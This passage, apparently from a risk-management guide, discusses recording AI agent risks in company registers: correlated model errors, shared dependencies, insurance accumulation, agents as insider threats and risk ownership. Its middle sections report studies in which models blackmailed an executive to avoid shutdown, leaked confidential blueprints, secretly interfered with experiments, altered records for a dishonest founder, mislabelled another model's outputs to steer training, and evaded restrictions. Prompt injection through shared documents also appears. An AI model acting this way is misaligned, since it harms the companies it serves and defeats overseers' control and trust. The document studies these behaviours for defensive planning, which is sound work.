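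Quinn and colleagues recognise the general problem. They advise leaders to look for shared risks that need a central response, to understand how business functions depend on computer systems, and to consider consequences that spread, such as those of a supplier's outage. They also warn that an enterprise's combined risk may differ from the sum of its registers, and that formulas should not replace judgement. A risk officer who followed this advice might well notice the danger of a joint failure. But the steps for merging registers only rearrange risks that someone has already recorded, so the joint failure will be missing unless someone adds a row for it.

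In the mixed case, that row would have a likelihood of 0.1%, an impact of $10 million and an exposure of $10,000 a year. The company should then lower the likelihood in each agent's own row from 1% to 0.9% so that it does not count the shared cause twice. Because an exposure of $10,000 would not rank high on many lists, the company should also compare the $10 million impact with its risk capacity, Quinn and colleagues' term for the most risk an organisation can endure.

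### What agents have in common

To write such a row, someone has to know which causes the agents share. The following are the most likely.

| Shared item | How agents could fail together |
|---|---|
| Model | Every agent misreads the same unusual invoice format |
| Provider | An outage stops all the agents, or an automatic update changes how they behave |
| Prompt template | Teams copy a badly worded instruction from one agent to the next |
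| Tool | A currency service returns yesterday's exchange rates |
| Credential store | A thief who opens it can act as any of the agents |
| Input | A document that many agents read contains a prompt injection |

Some of these causes extend well beyond one company. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI risks, lists prompt injections that spread from agent to agent and flaws in widely used standards such as the Model Context Protocol.

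Agents share suppliers, tools and passwords, as conventional software does, but they also share judgement. If 200 clerks receive a strange instruction, some will probably query it, because they differ in experience and temperament. Copies of one model vary much less. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models' choices were much more alike than people's when there was no reward for agreeing or disagreeing. People also did much better than the models when the task rewarded different choices, so telling agents to act differently from one another may not help much.

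Stolen credentials for one shared product can expose the data of many companies. Drift, a chat product from the software company Salesloft, connected to its customers' Salesforce databases, which hold records of those companies' own customers and sales. In August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from the databases of hundreds of companies. The tokens already gave them Drift's access, so they did not have to guess a password or deceive an employee at each company.

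Any of those companies could reasonably have given a breach at one small supplier a low likelihood in its register. Anyone adding up those ratings would have expected a few scattered thefts, not hundreds in the same month. The thieves exploited access that customers had delegated to a product, so the case is weak evidence of how agents behave. It is still relevant to a company that keeps all its agents' keys in one place. That company's register needs a row for the theft of the whole store, with an impact based on everything the keys can open.

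### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using models from several providers protects against an outage or a stolen key at any one of them. It protects much less well against wrong answers, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

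| | 71 models | 349 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, on average | 60% | 42% |
| Expected from random guessing | 33% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Pairs from the same company also agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points among the 71 models and 7 among the 349.

The 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so entering it in a register as the chance that two agents fail together would be a mistake. Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 0.6%. If they always go wrong on the same questions, they give the same wrong answer on 6%. Random guessing is also a low baseline, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because some wrong answers are more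 tempting than others.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so much of their agreement means nothing. The measure removes the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

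A similarity score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. The tests were all multiple choice, which is quite different from agent tasks such as paying invoices.

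In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, a task closer to the work of agents. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what remained. The more capable the two models in a pair were, the more closely their remaining trading patterns matched. Having the same provider made no statistically significant difference. This does not really contradict Kim and colleagues, because seven models make only 21 pairs, too few to detect an effect of a few percentage points.

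The correlation limits how much a company gains from using more agents. Suppose that N agents each make an estimate and the company uses the average. Ross and colleagues describe how much the shared and individual errors make that average vary:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of a single agent's errors and ρ is the average correlation between agents. The first term shrinks as the company adds agents, but the second stays the same. In the trading scenarios, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of agents would remove only about half the variance. If the agents were independent, 200 of them would reduce the variance to about 0.0001.

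*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations probably overstate how much the models share faulty reasoning, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two excellent forecasters who both gave a 60% chance to an event that did not happen would have identical errors. Some of the correlation may also come from the models having seen some of the answers in training.

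A company may do better to measure how much models differ than to rely on their makers' names. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measures this with file compression. If two models' answers take up little more space compressed together than one set does alone, they share many patterns. The study calculated this for 38 models, adjusted for character frequency, and compared the results with the models' mistakes on ten other tests. On a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than chance, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. Choosing the least similar models might therefore roughly halve the excess shared failure. The models worked without tools, so it is unclear whether the same would be true of agents.

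### Does a majority vote help?

A second or third agent can still be useful when agents' mistakes are correlated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote a program to the same specification. Those programs failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. The new experiment used coding agents with 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test, and the researchers ran those programs on a million random inputs.

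Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many had the same geometrical error, which appeared in programs from different agents and in all three languages. They used the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Ron and colleagues then combined the programs in every possible group of three and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The improvement is real, but one very bad program accounts for more than half of the failures behind the 387 average. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173. Voting removes a mistake that only one member of the group makes, but not one that two members share. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

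A company can run a similar test on its own agents. Suppose it sends the same 1,000 forged invoices to two agents, and each agent pays 50 of them. If their mistakes were independent, only about two or three invoices would be paid by both. If both pay the same 40, most of their mistakes have a common cause, and the second agent adds little protection.

Some controls avoid the problem because they do not use a language model. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes an investment system in which 21 agents build portfolios, warns that a shared model could turn 21 methods into "a single hidden bet". It recommends using several models and mixing the agents with conventional programs that follow fixed rules. In a system that pays invoices, such a program could add up each supplier's payments for the week. It may contain errors, but it won't misread an invoice in the same way as the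 agents.

### When every agent reads the same falsehood

Even quite different models can fail together if they rely on the same false information. Ross and colleagues tested shared information in a simulated market for a single asset, where agents traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. When the agents had accurate information, agreement between them was useful because prices followed the asset's true value more closely as the share of agents rose.

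The researchers then gave every agent commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When only agents traded, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level in a market of random traders. The result partly reflects agents following planted instructions, much as in a prompt injection, because the commentary also told them to trade on the lower value. Each simulated market used copies of one model, so the experiment did not test whether a mix of models would have produced smaller errors.

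A company's agents may also depend on a shared supplier list. If a fraudster changes one supplier's bank details in that list, every agent that pays the supplier will send money to the wrong account, whichever model it uses. The likelihood in the joint row depends on how well the company protects the list, and the impact depends on how many agents use it.

### Errors that pass from one agent to another

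Agents can also fail one after another. Suppose one agent maintains supplier records, the invoice agent uses them to make payments, and a third agent uses the payments to forecast how much cash the company will need. A mistake in the records could cause a wrong payment and then a wrong forecast. The register would probably list these risks in three rows with three owners.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes recording such connections in a graph. Each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from one agent to another if the second uses the first's output or calls on it for help. When an agent fails a test, the software blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through other agents. Agents that feed into each other would create a loop, so the graph represents each round as a separate point and limits the number of rounds.

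In a simulation of 17 agents at a financial institution, an agent that manages trades fails. The software blocks the two agents that use its output directly and the four that depend on it through other agents, while the other ten keep working. The graph also gives each blocked agent a severity score, which rises by 15 for each failed agent upstream and by 5 for each blocked one.

The number six follows from the rule and the arrows that Narayanan and Nagaraj drew. The simulation did not test whether a bad output would spoil the next agent's work. That agent might notice the error or not need the information. Blocking all six is cautious, but it could stop useful work unnecessarily. The graph still improves on separate rows because a manager can see at once which activities depend on the failed agent.

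However, the inventory has an important gap because it records each agent's model only as a detail about that agent, with no arrow from a shared model to the agents that run on it. In the simulation, three other high-risk agents keep working after the failure, and they would do so even if they used the failed agent's model and that model had caused the problem. Narayanan and Nagaraj partly address this by suspending an agent for new tests whenever its provider changes the model version. These tests would catch a bad update, but not a fault that the model had always had.

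The gap is easy to fill because the inventory already contains the information. A company could add a point to the graph for each model, tool, credential store and shared document, with arrows to the agents that use it. If all 17 agents used one model, the graph would show that a failure in the model would reach all 17. The graph would then cover both common causes and errors that spread between agents.

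Agents that discuss a decision can also spread an error by agreeing with one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this false consensus and describes two causes. Agents with the same model, training or prompts may start with the same mistake, or agents may move towards what the others seem to think. As more agents adopt a wrong answer, it looks better supported to the rest.

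Suppose three agents vote on whether an invoice is genuine, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 0.7% of the time. If half of each agent's errors come from a shared cause, the figure rises to 2.7%, and if all of them do, it is 5%, no better than one agent. Making the agents vote before they see each other's answers would prevent them from copying one another, but it would not remove mistakes they already share.

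### Why insurers worry about many losses at once

Insurers have the same problem on a larger scale. They use the term accumulation for one event that leads to claims from many customers. Suppose an insurer covers 200 companies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million claim, and charges each of them $15,000 a year. It collects $3 million a year and expects to pay out $2 million. If the claims are independent, a very bad year is unlikely. If one faulty model causes all 200 companies to claim, the insurer owes $200 million, or about 67 years of premiums.

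*Underwriting the Agent Economy* identifies several ways this could happen. It puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%, so a flaw at any one of them could quickly affect many insured companies. A new attack that works on every model could cause many losses in a short time. A single court ruling could also make AI developers or their customers liable for a wider range of harm, which would raise expected claims from many policyholders even if no agent behaved differently.

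The proposal also mentions that each provider offers several families of models that fail in different ways, which mitigates the risk. The results from Kim and colleagues suggest that this helps only to a degree, since models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often than models from different companies did. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* analyzes how such insurance could work, and the concerns it raises are not evidence of what any particular insurer charges or excludes.

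Accumulation also affects a company that buys insurance for its own agents. Suppose its policy pays up to $1 million per claim and $2 million in total per year. A single agent's failure costs $50,000, so the company could reasonably enter "transfer" as the response in all 200 rows. If all 200 agents failed together, the loss would be $10 million, and the company would pay at least $8 million of it.

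## Is an AI agent an insider threat?

An AI agent that has been given access to a company's payment system can do harm without breaking in. Security staff use the term "insider threat" for the harm that people with trusted access can do, and many now apply it to agents. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 security chiefs that found insider risk from agents at 95% of companies. Trellix, which ran the survey, sells security software. Microsoft has made the same comparison, according to *Microsoft warns AI agents could pose insider security risks to businesses* (Firoz, 2026).

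Calling an AI agent an insider threat affects what goes into the register. Most large companies already have a row for insider threats, with a likelihood based on human cases and controls designed for people. A risk manager who files an agent under the same heading may reuse that likelihood and those controls.

### Definitions written for people

Two American definitions are widely used. The *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman et al., 2021), from the CERT division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, defines an insider threat as the potential for an individual with past or present authorised access to use that access to harm the organisation, intentionally or not. It defines insider risk as the likelihood and impact of such a threat, and recommends entering it in the risk register. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security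 Agency (CISA), similarly defines an insider as "any person" with authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources.

Neither definition requires malice. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) reviewed the literature and found that most definitions of an insider depend on access rather than bad intentions. The word "person" is the obstacle to counting agents as insiders. One definition collected by IT Law Wiki instead refers to an "entity" that is authorised to use a system but uses it in a way not approved by those who granted the authority. When the invoice agent splits an invoice, it fits that wording exactly.

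Official guidance has not settled whether an AI agent is an insider threat. CISA revised its guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026, but the new material on AI covers only its use to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) warns that organisations relying on the guide to cover agents will have a gap in their coverage.

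### Malicious, negligent and compromised insiders

Security staff usually sort insider incidents into the three kinds Security Magazine lists: malicious, negligent and compromised. Each has a rough equivalent for the invoice agent.

| Kind | A clerk | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Steals supplier data after missing a promotion | Breaks the company's rules in pursuit of a goal the company does not want |
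| Negligent | Emails a confidential file to the wrong address | Reads $410 as $4,100 and overpays |
| Compromised | Loses a password to a thief, who logs in as the clerk | Follows instructions that a fraudster hid in an invoice |

The second row is the closest match. The first fits less well because CISA describes malicious insiders as people who want personal gain or have a grievance, and an agent that splits an invoice has neither motive. CISA's negligent insiders include people who know a policy and choose to ignore it, which is closer to what the agent did. "Misuse of authorised access", a heading in CERT's list of common scenarios, fits even better.

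The third comparison can lead a company to the wrong response. When a thief steals a clerk's password, changing the password stops the thief. A fraudster who uses prompt injection never has the agent's key, so changing the key doesn't stop the fraudster. The agent is more like a clerk who has been talked into making a payment by a caller, so the company has to restrict what the agent reads or which accounts the agent can pay.

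The three kinds also leave out cooperation between people and agents. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compared NPSA's guidance with an analysis of a scheming AI (one that secretly pursues its own goals) at a company called RobotCorp. The analysis omitted the possibility that an AI might influence employees or give a malicious outsider access to the company's systems. An employee can also misuse an agent, as in the earlier example of the insider who asked a patching agent to delete firewall logs. The risk register needs a row for that incident that names both the employee and the agent.

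### What the comparison gets right

The invoice agent has the valid credentials, direct access to sensitive data and mandate to act autonomously that Gibson (2026) lists in *AI agents without enforced scope the next insider threat*. It can also learn which suppliers the company pays and how large their bills usually are, so a wrong payment may look routine. SecureWorld quotes the security chief of SailPoint, an identity-management company, on how hard it is to distinguish malice, error and a stolen account when the credentials are legitimate.

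It is therefore reasonable to assume slow detection when estimating impact. In the Trellix survey, detection and response took an average of 15 hours. The invoice agent makes about 1,250 payments in that time, which could total $12.5 million at $10,000 each. A daily cap of $500,000 would limit the total to $500,000, or $1 million if the 15 hours ran past midnight.

Three measures that CERT recommends for people work for agents with small changes.

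- **Least privilege:** each person or program gets only the access its task requires. The invoice agent might pay only bank accounts already on the approved supplier list.
- **Separation of duties:** no one controls every step of a sensitive transaction. The agent that pays suppliers should not be able to add one to the list or raise its own limit.
- **Prompt removal of access:** the company closes an employee's accounts when the employee leaves. For a retired agent, it also has to cancel tokens, scheduled jobs and any keys copied into other programs.

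Cutting off one agent's access is harder if several agents share a key, because cancelling the key stops them all. A company that gives each agent its own identity can remove one agent without interrupting the others.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) takes the comparison furthest, arguing that the insider risk from AI models in sensitive government work is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by staff, because both combine privileged access with an ability to act against the organisation. It also points out that most government insider programmes cover only people. The argument is convincing for impact, since a leaked file does the same damage whoever sends it. It does not establish how likely agents are to leak files, and most of the paper's evidence comes from laboratory tests.

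### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

The best-known of these tests is *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It gave 16 models from several developers the role of "Alex", an agent that oversees email at a fictional company. Alex could read all the company's correspondence and send messages without approval.

In the blackmail scenario, Alex learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. In the espionage scenario, a competitor asks Alex for confidential military blueprints. The researchers varied whether the model faced a threat of replacement and whether the company's new direction conflicted with a goal in the model's instructions, which was usually to serve American interests. They ran each test 100 times per model.

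| Model | Blackmail: threat and conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Espionage: conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% | 6% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and one model leaked information in a single run. So these conditions caused the behaviour, at least in these scenarios. The wording of the goal also affected how often a model leaked. Claude Opus 4 leaked the blueprints in 84% of runs when its goal was individual autonomy, but in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first.

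Explicit instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information helped less than a company might hope. They reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37% and its espionage rate from 96% to 75%.

Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was highly artificial. The researchers closed off the honest alternatives, for example by making the board unreachable, so the model had to choose between failure and harm. They also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. The affair and the shutdown appeared close together in a short set of emails, which may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses a detail because its inclusion suggests it matters.

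Another objection is that the models may have recognised a test. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether the situation was real. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. This could mean that artificial tests underestimate the problem. But these figures imply an overall rate of between 16% and 30%, depending on how the model acted in the runs where it gave no answer. Adding the question had lowered the rate from at least 86%, so small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model.

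None of these percentages belongs in the likelihood column, because in FAIR's terms, 96% is only the chance that a threatening event leads to harm. The company would also need to know how often an agent faces replacement while holding compromising information about the person responsible, with no honest way to object. Nobody has measured that frequency, and it should be close to zero for an invoice agent with no access to executives' email. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use when it published the study.

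### What later models did

The 2025 rates are out of date. Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026). A longer account of the same work, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), traces the earlier failures mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with very little tool use.

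A misbehaviour rate of zero on a well-known test is weaker evidence than it looks, because a developer can train a model to pass the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had been trained on scenarios like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

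Lynch and colleagues also tested newer models from six developers in different scenarios, running each scenario 20 times per model. In the first, an agent at an AI laboratory objects to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid its interference in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly, though many interfered openly without permission.

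In the second scenario, which is closer to ordinary business, a company founder who has paid himself $35,000 asks an agent to help close the company and tidy its files. In all 20 runs with DeepSeek V4, the agent altered records that could serve as evidence. It did so in 13 runs with GPT-5.5, one with Claude Opus 4.8 and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a third scenario, about a misleading safety claim, no model sent confidential information outside the company in more than three runs.

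These results have some of the same weaknesses as the 2025 ones. The researchers searched for scenarios that produced failures and worked on some models more than others, so they warn against using the rates to rank models. Twenty runs is also a small sample, since a model that misbehaves 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of not misbehaving in any of them.

The founder's request matters more for a risk register than blackmail does, because it requires only a dishonest user with ordinary tasks to assign, while the blackmail depended on a threat to the agent and a secret affair. The request also fits none of the three kinds of insider well, since the agent was cooperating with someone entitled to give it instructions.

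### Where the comparison fails

Much of CERT's advice concerns hiring, stress, positive incentives and dismissals. CISA describes insiders who want to "get even" after missing a promotion or bonus. An agent has no salary, career or criminal record. A company can't deter it with the threat of prosecution or look for debts that might tempt it to steal.

For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to personal circumstances is the situation the company puts it in. Blockport's *Anthropic probed Claude AI that planned blackmail, cheated* describes Anthropic's research on an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found an internal pattern that they labelled "desperation", which rose under pressure and made blackmail and cheating more likely. This finding suggests that companies should avoid giving an agent a demanding goal and no acceptable way to report failure, although the label does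 not establish that the model felt anything.

Testing can partly replace vetting. Pistillo and colleagues propose adversarial tests in conditions that match the intended use, continuous monitoring, and controls that prevent harm even if an agent gets past both. They also want rules on which behaviour would lead to a model losing its access. A company can run far more tests on an agent than on a job applicant, but the results apply only to the version tested.

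#### Copies and updates

One AI model can run as thousands of copies. This makes testing more efficient than it is for clerks, who each need their own background check, because a result for one copy is informative about all copies with the same instructions and tools. It also makes stopping one copy less effective than dismissing a dishonest clerk, because the remaining copies have the same tendency.

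Copies of an agent also weaken separation of duties. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether another model had obeyed its instructions, using 18 records of Claude refusing on ethical grounds. When told that an accurate label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time, compared with 3% when the stated consequence was reversed. GPT-5.5 was wrong 11% of the time under the first prompt. The records concerned issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so the difference between the two developers' models may not hold for invoices. Even so, a company that has one agent approve another's payments should not count this as full separation of duties.

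An agent's behaviour may change overnight when its provider updates the model, while people rarely change so suddenly. In the founder scenario, Gemini 3 Flash altered records in 13 of 20 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Updates do not always improve behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 altered records in two runs, version 4.6 in eight, version 4.7 in three and version 4.8 in one, although some of that variation may be chance.

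#### Disputed intent

In a 2025 study, Anthropic attributed the harmful acts to "deliberate strategic reasoning", because many models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then explained why they would use it. But it also warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way fiction about AI often does. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

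The dispute matters in practice because, as Lynch and colleagues point out, a model that fails to notice a harm needs different safeguards from one that notices and goes ahead. GPT-5.5 helped the founder in some runs, refused in another, and in yet another warned the investors against his orders. A company can respond to such differences without a theory of machine intention. It can repeat the invoice test with the purpose of the $10,000 limit written into the agent's instructions. If the splitting stops, clearer instructions may be enough, at least in the situations tested. If it continues, the company needs a control outside the agent.

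### Can human cases supply a likelihood?

CERT's collection contains more than 3,000 insider incidents, gathered since 2001, in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. It is a good source of scenarios, methods and costs, but it cannot be used to estimate the probability of an incident, because nobody knows how many insiders had similar access and did nothing wrong, or how many did wrong and went unnoticed.

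Surveys of employers come closer. Gardner and colleagues cite one by the Ponemon Institute in which 60% of organisations had at least 20 insider incidents a year. That figure is a share of organisations, but a row in a risk register requires a rate for one particular risk. Even a perfect rate for human clerks would be difficult to convert into a rate for an agent. Suppose that one clerk in 5,000 commits payment fraud in any year. The company could apply this rate to its agent in several ways.

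| What counts as one clerk | Number of "clerks" | Chance of fraud in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The agent as a whole | 1 | 0.02% |
| Each 10,000 invoices a year | 73 | 1.5% |
| Each copy, if 1,000 run at once | 1,000 | 18% |

The answers differ by a factor of about 900, and the human data provide no basis for choosing among them. The last two calculations also assume that the imaginary clerks act independently, but copies of one model do not act independently.

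Records of how agents behave in use are a better starting point. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the company's monitoring found that the model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). If the invoice agent needed five completions for each of its 730,000 payments a year, that rate would mean fewer than 365 such events annually. Many might be harmless, and Anthropic's work may differ greatly from paying invoices. But the rate is per completion, so the company can replace it with one from its own records after a few months.

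Cases involving human insiders are more useful for estimating impact. SecureWorld cites research in which 41% of organisations put the cost of their most serious insider incident at between $1 million and $10 million. A company can use such figures to check whether its own estimate is plausible, then adjust that estimate for the agent's permissions and speed.

### Contractor, new employee, machine or legal agent?

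Other comparisons lead to different entries in the register. The table applies five of them to the split invoice.

| Comparison | Description of the risk | Evidence for likelihood | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | The agent misuses valid access to avoid an approval | Past misuse by staff | Least privilege, separation of duties |
| Contractor | A supplier's product breaks the company's payment rules | The supplier's record | Contract terms, notice of changes, access that expires |
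| New employee | The agent does not know what the approval is for | Mistakes under supervision | Clear instructions, a low limit at first |
| Faulty machine | Payment software turns one invoice into two payments | Failure rate in tests | Repeated testing, a weekly total, an off switch |
| Legal agent | The agent makes a payment outside its authority | Number of decisions near its limits | Written limits, a check of authority before payment |

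Contractors already count as insiders under CISA's scheme, which also includes vendors and system flaws that expose an organisation's resources. Comparing an AI agent to a contractor is useful because it draws attention to the provider, who can change the model without the company's involvement. The comparison is less useful for rules that only the company knows, because a provider can't be expected to know why a particular approver must see invoices above $10,000.

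Treating the agent as a new employee encourages managers to start with small payments and check a sample. The danger is that they will then raise its limit as they would for a clerk who had made no serious mistakes for a year, even though the agent's good record may be little evidence of how a replacement model will behave.

Treating an AI agent as a faulty machine avoids the argument about intent. It also gives the best method for estimating likelihood, which is to test the agent repeatedly and after every modification, as engineers expect to do with equipment. But the comparison can mislead people about controls, because an agent, unlike a faulty valve, may look for a way around them.

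In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, within a certain authority. This comparison fits the split invoice best because it distinguishes what the company authorised from what the payment system allowed. Developers' rules for their models resemble a legal agent's duties in some respects. Lynch and colleagues quote Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, under which the model should raise concerns or decline when it has doubts. Under OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, a model should likewise refuse to assist with crime but should not take vigilante action. However, an AI agent cannot pay damages or lose a professional licence, so the company has to enforce the limits itself.

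As an alternative to all five, Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. On that view, the company should correct its existing excessive permissions instead of adding rows about agents. This is sound advice for an agent running in an administrator's account, but it would not have prevented the split invoice.

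Whether a risk register classes an agent as an insider, a machine or a contractor can also determine where an investigation starts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes tests in which Claude models attacked real systems after a misconfiguration connected a supposedly closed exercise to the internet. Investigators would look first at the models under an insider entry, at the configuration under a machine entry, and at the outside firm that built the exercise under a contractor entry. Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, and found no attempt to hide them.

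A company can use different comparisons for different parts of the same row. For the split invoice, it could take the category from CERT's insider scenarios, the description from the law of agency, and the frequency from tests like those an engineer would run on a machine.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | When a large invoice is due and the approver is away, the invoice agent exceeds its authority by splitting the invoice into payments below $10,000, and no person checks it. |
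| Category | Misuse of authorised access |
| Frequency | 12 a year (plausible range 2 to 34), based on 50 tests of the current model version |
| Response | Appoint a second approver, apply a weekly limit to each supplier, and repeat the tests after any change of model or instructions. |

If the agent splits no invoices in 50 new test runs with the second approver and the weekly limit in place, the company can be about 95% confident that the agent now splits invoices in fewer than 6% of such runs.

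## Who owns an agent's risk under the three lines model?

The row for the split invoice still has no risk owner. The head of accounts payable uses the agent, a technical team wrote its instructions and connected its tools, an identity team issued its credential, and an outside vendor can change its model. Each controls part of the risk and could reasonably expect one of the others to deal with it. Many companies settle such questions with the three lines model, which divides the work of managing risk among the people who run the business, the specialists who advise and challenge them, and the internal auditors.

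### From "lines of defence" to lines

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published the current version of the three lines model in July 2020. The board, which is above the lines, sets the risk appetite, delegates authority to management and oversees internal audit. First-line staff do the company's ordinary work, including back-office work such as accounts payable, and manage the risks of that work. Second-line staff contribute expertise in areas such as compliance and security, and monitor and challenge the first line. The third line, internal audit, gives the board independent assurance.

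In the split-invoice case, the head of accounts payable (first line) has to make sure that a person approves every large invoice. A risk officer (second line) might ask why the limit applies to each payment separately. An internal auditor (third line) would sample large invoices, check whether a person approved them, and report the result to the board even if management disliked it.

The 2013 version was called "three lines of defence". When the IIA (2020) announced the update, it explained that risk decisions are as much about seizing opportunities as about defence. The update was also meant to encourage more collaboration between departments, according to Compliance Week's *Comparing the IIA's new 'Three Lines Model' to the old one*. Another commentary, *New Three Lines Model a Big Improvement*, welcomes the end of a rule that put all compliance work in the second line even though American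 guidelines give compliance officers a role in senior management.

For agents, the most useful clarification is that the lines are roles, not departments, so one team, or even one person, may have both first-line and second-line duties. The identity team has both, since it operates a control when it issues a credential and challenges its colleagues when it asks why an agent needs so much access. Internal audit, however, may not make management's decisions, and it must decline to give assurance on anything it runs or has recently run.

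### Schuett's case for the model

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) proposed that AI developers such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft use the three lines model. Most listed companies already used it, but Schuett found no public sign that these developers did.

Schuett expects the model to expose gaps, which can arise when two teams each assume that the other is handling a risk, or when the person responsible lacks the time, information or skill to handle it. Schuett also expects internal auditors to find practices that look good on paper but fail in use, for example because people can get round them, and considers this one of the best arguments for the model. Internal auditors also give directors, who work part-time and depend on executives for information, a second source.

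Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk and concedes that these arguments rest on plausibility. A survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany offers some evidence about internal audit alone. Managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But the survey measured perceptions, and managers who have just been through an audit may feel safer even if the risk has not fallen.

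Schuett also reports several criticisms. Second-line staff may lack the expertise to challenge the first line, and may not realise that they see only what it chooses to show them. Both problems could be worse with an agent, because the technical team that built it probably also built the dashboard the risk officer reads. Other critics warn that the model can create a false sense of security, since "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett takes these criticisms seriously but does not think they discredit the whole model, and argues that its success depends mostly on how a company applies it.

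The proposal fits companies that develop agents better than companies that use them. The people who can change the model are first-line staff at the developer, so the company with the invoice agent does not employ them.

### Four candidates for one column

NIST's guide to risk registers requires a risk owner to have accountability and authority, and to be constantly informed about the risk. None of the four candidates meets all three requirements.

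| Candidate | Informed? | Accountable? | Authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of accounts payable | Sees payments and suppliers' complaints, but not changes to the agent | Yes, for all supplier payments | Can change the approval process, but not the agent |
| Technical team | Sees logs and test results, but may not know the payment rules | Only for building the agent as requested | Can change the instructions and tools |
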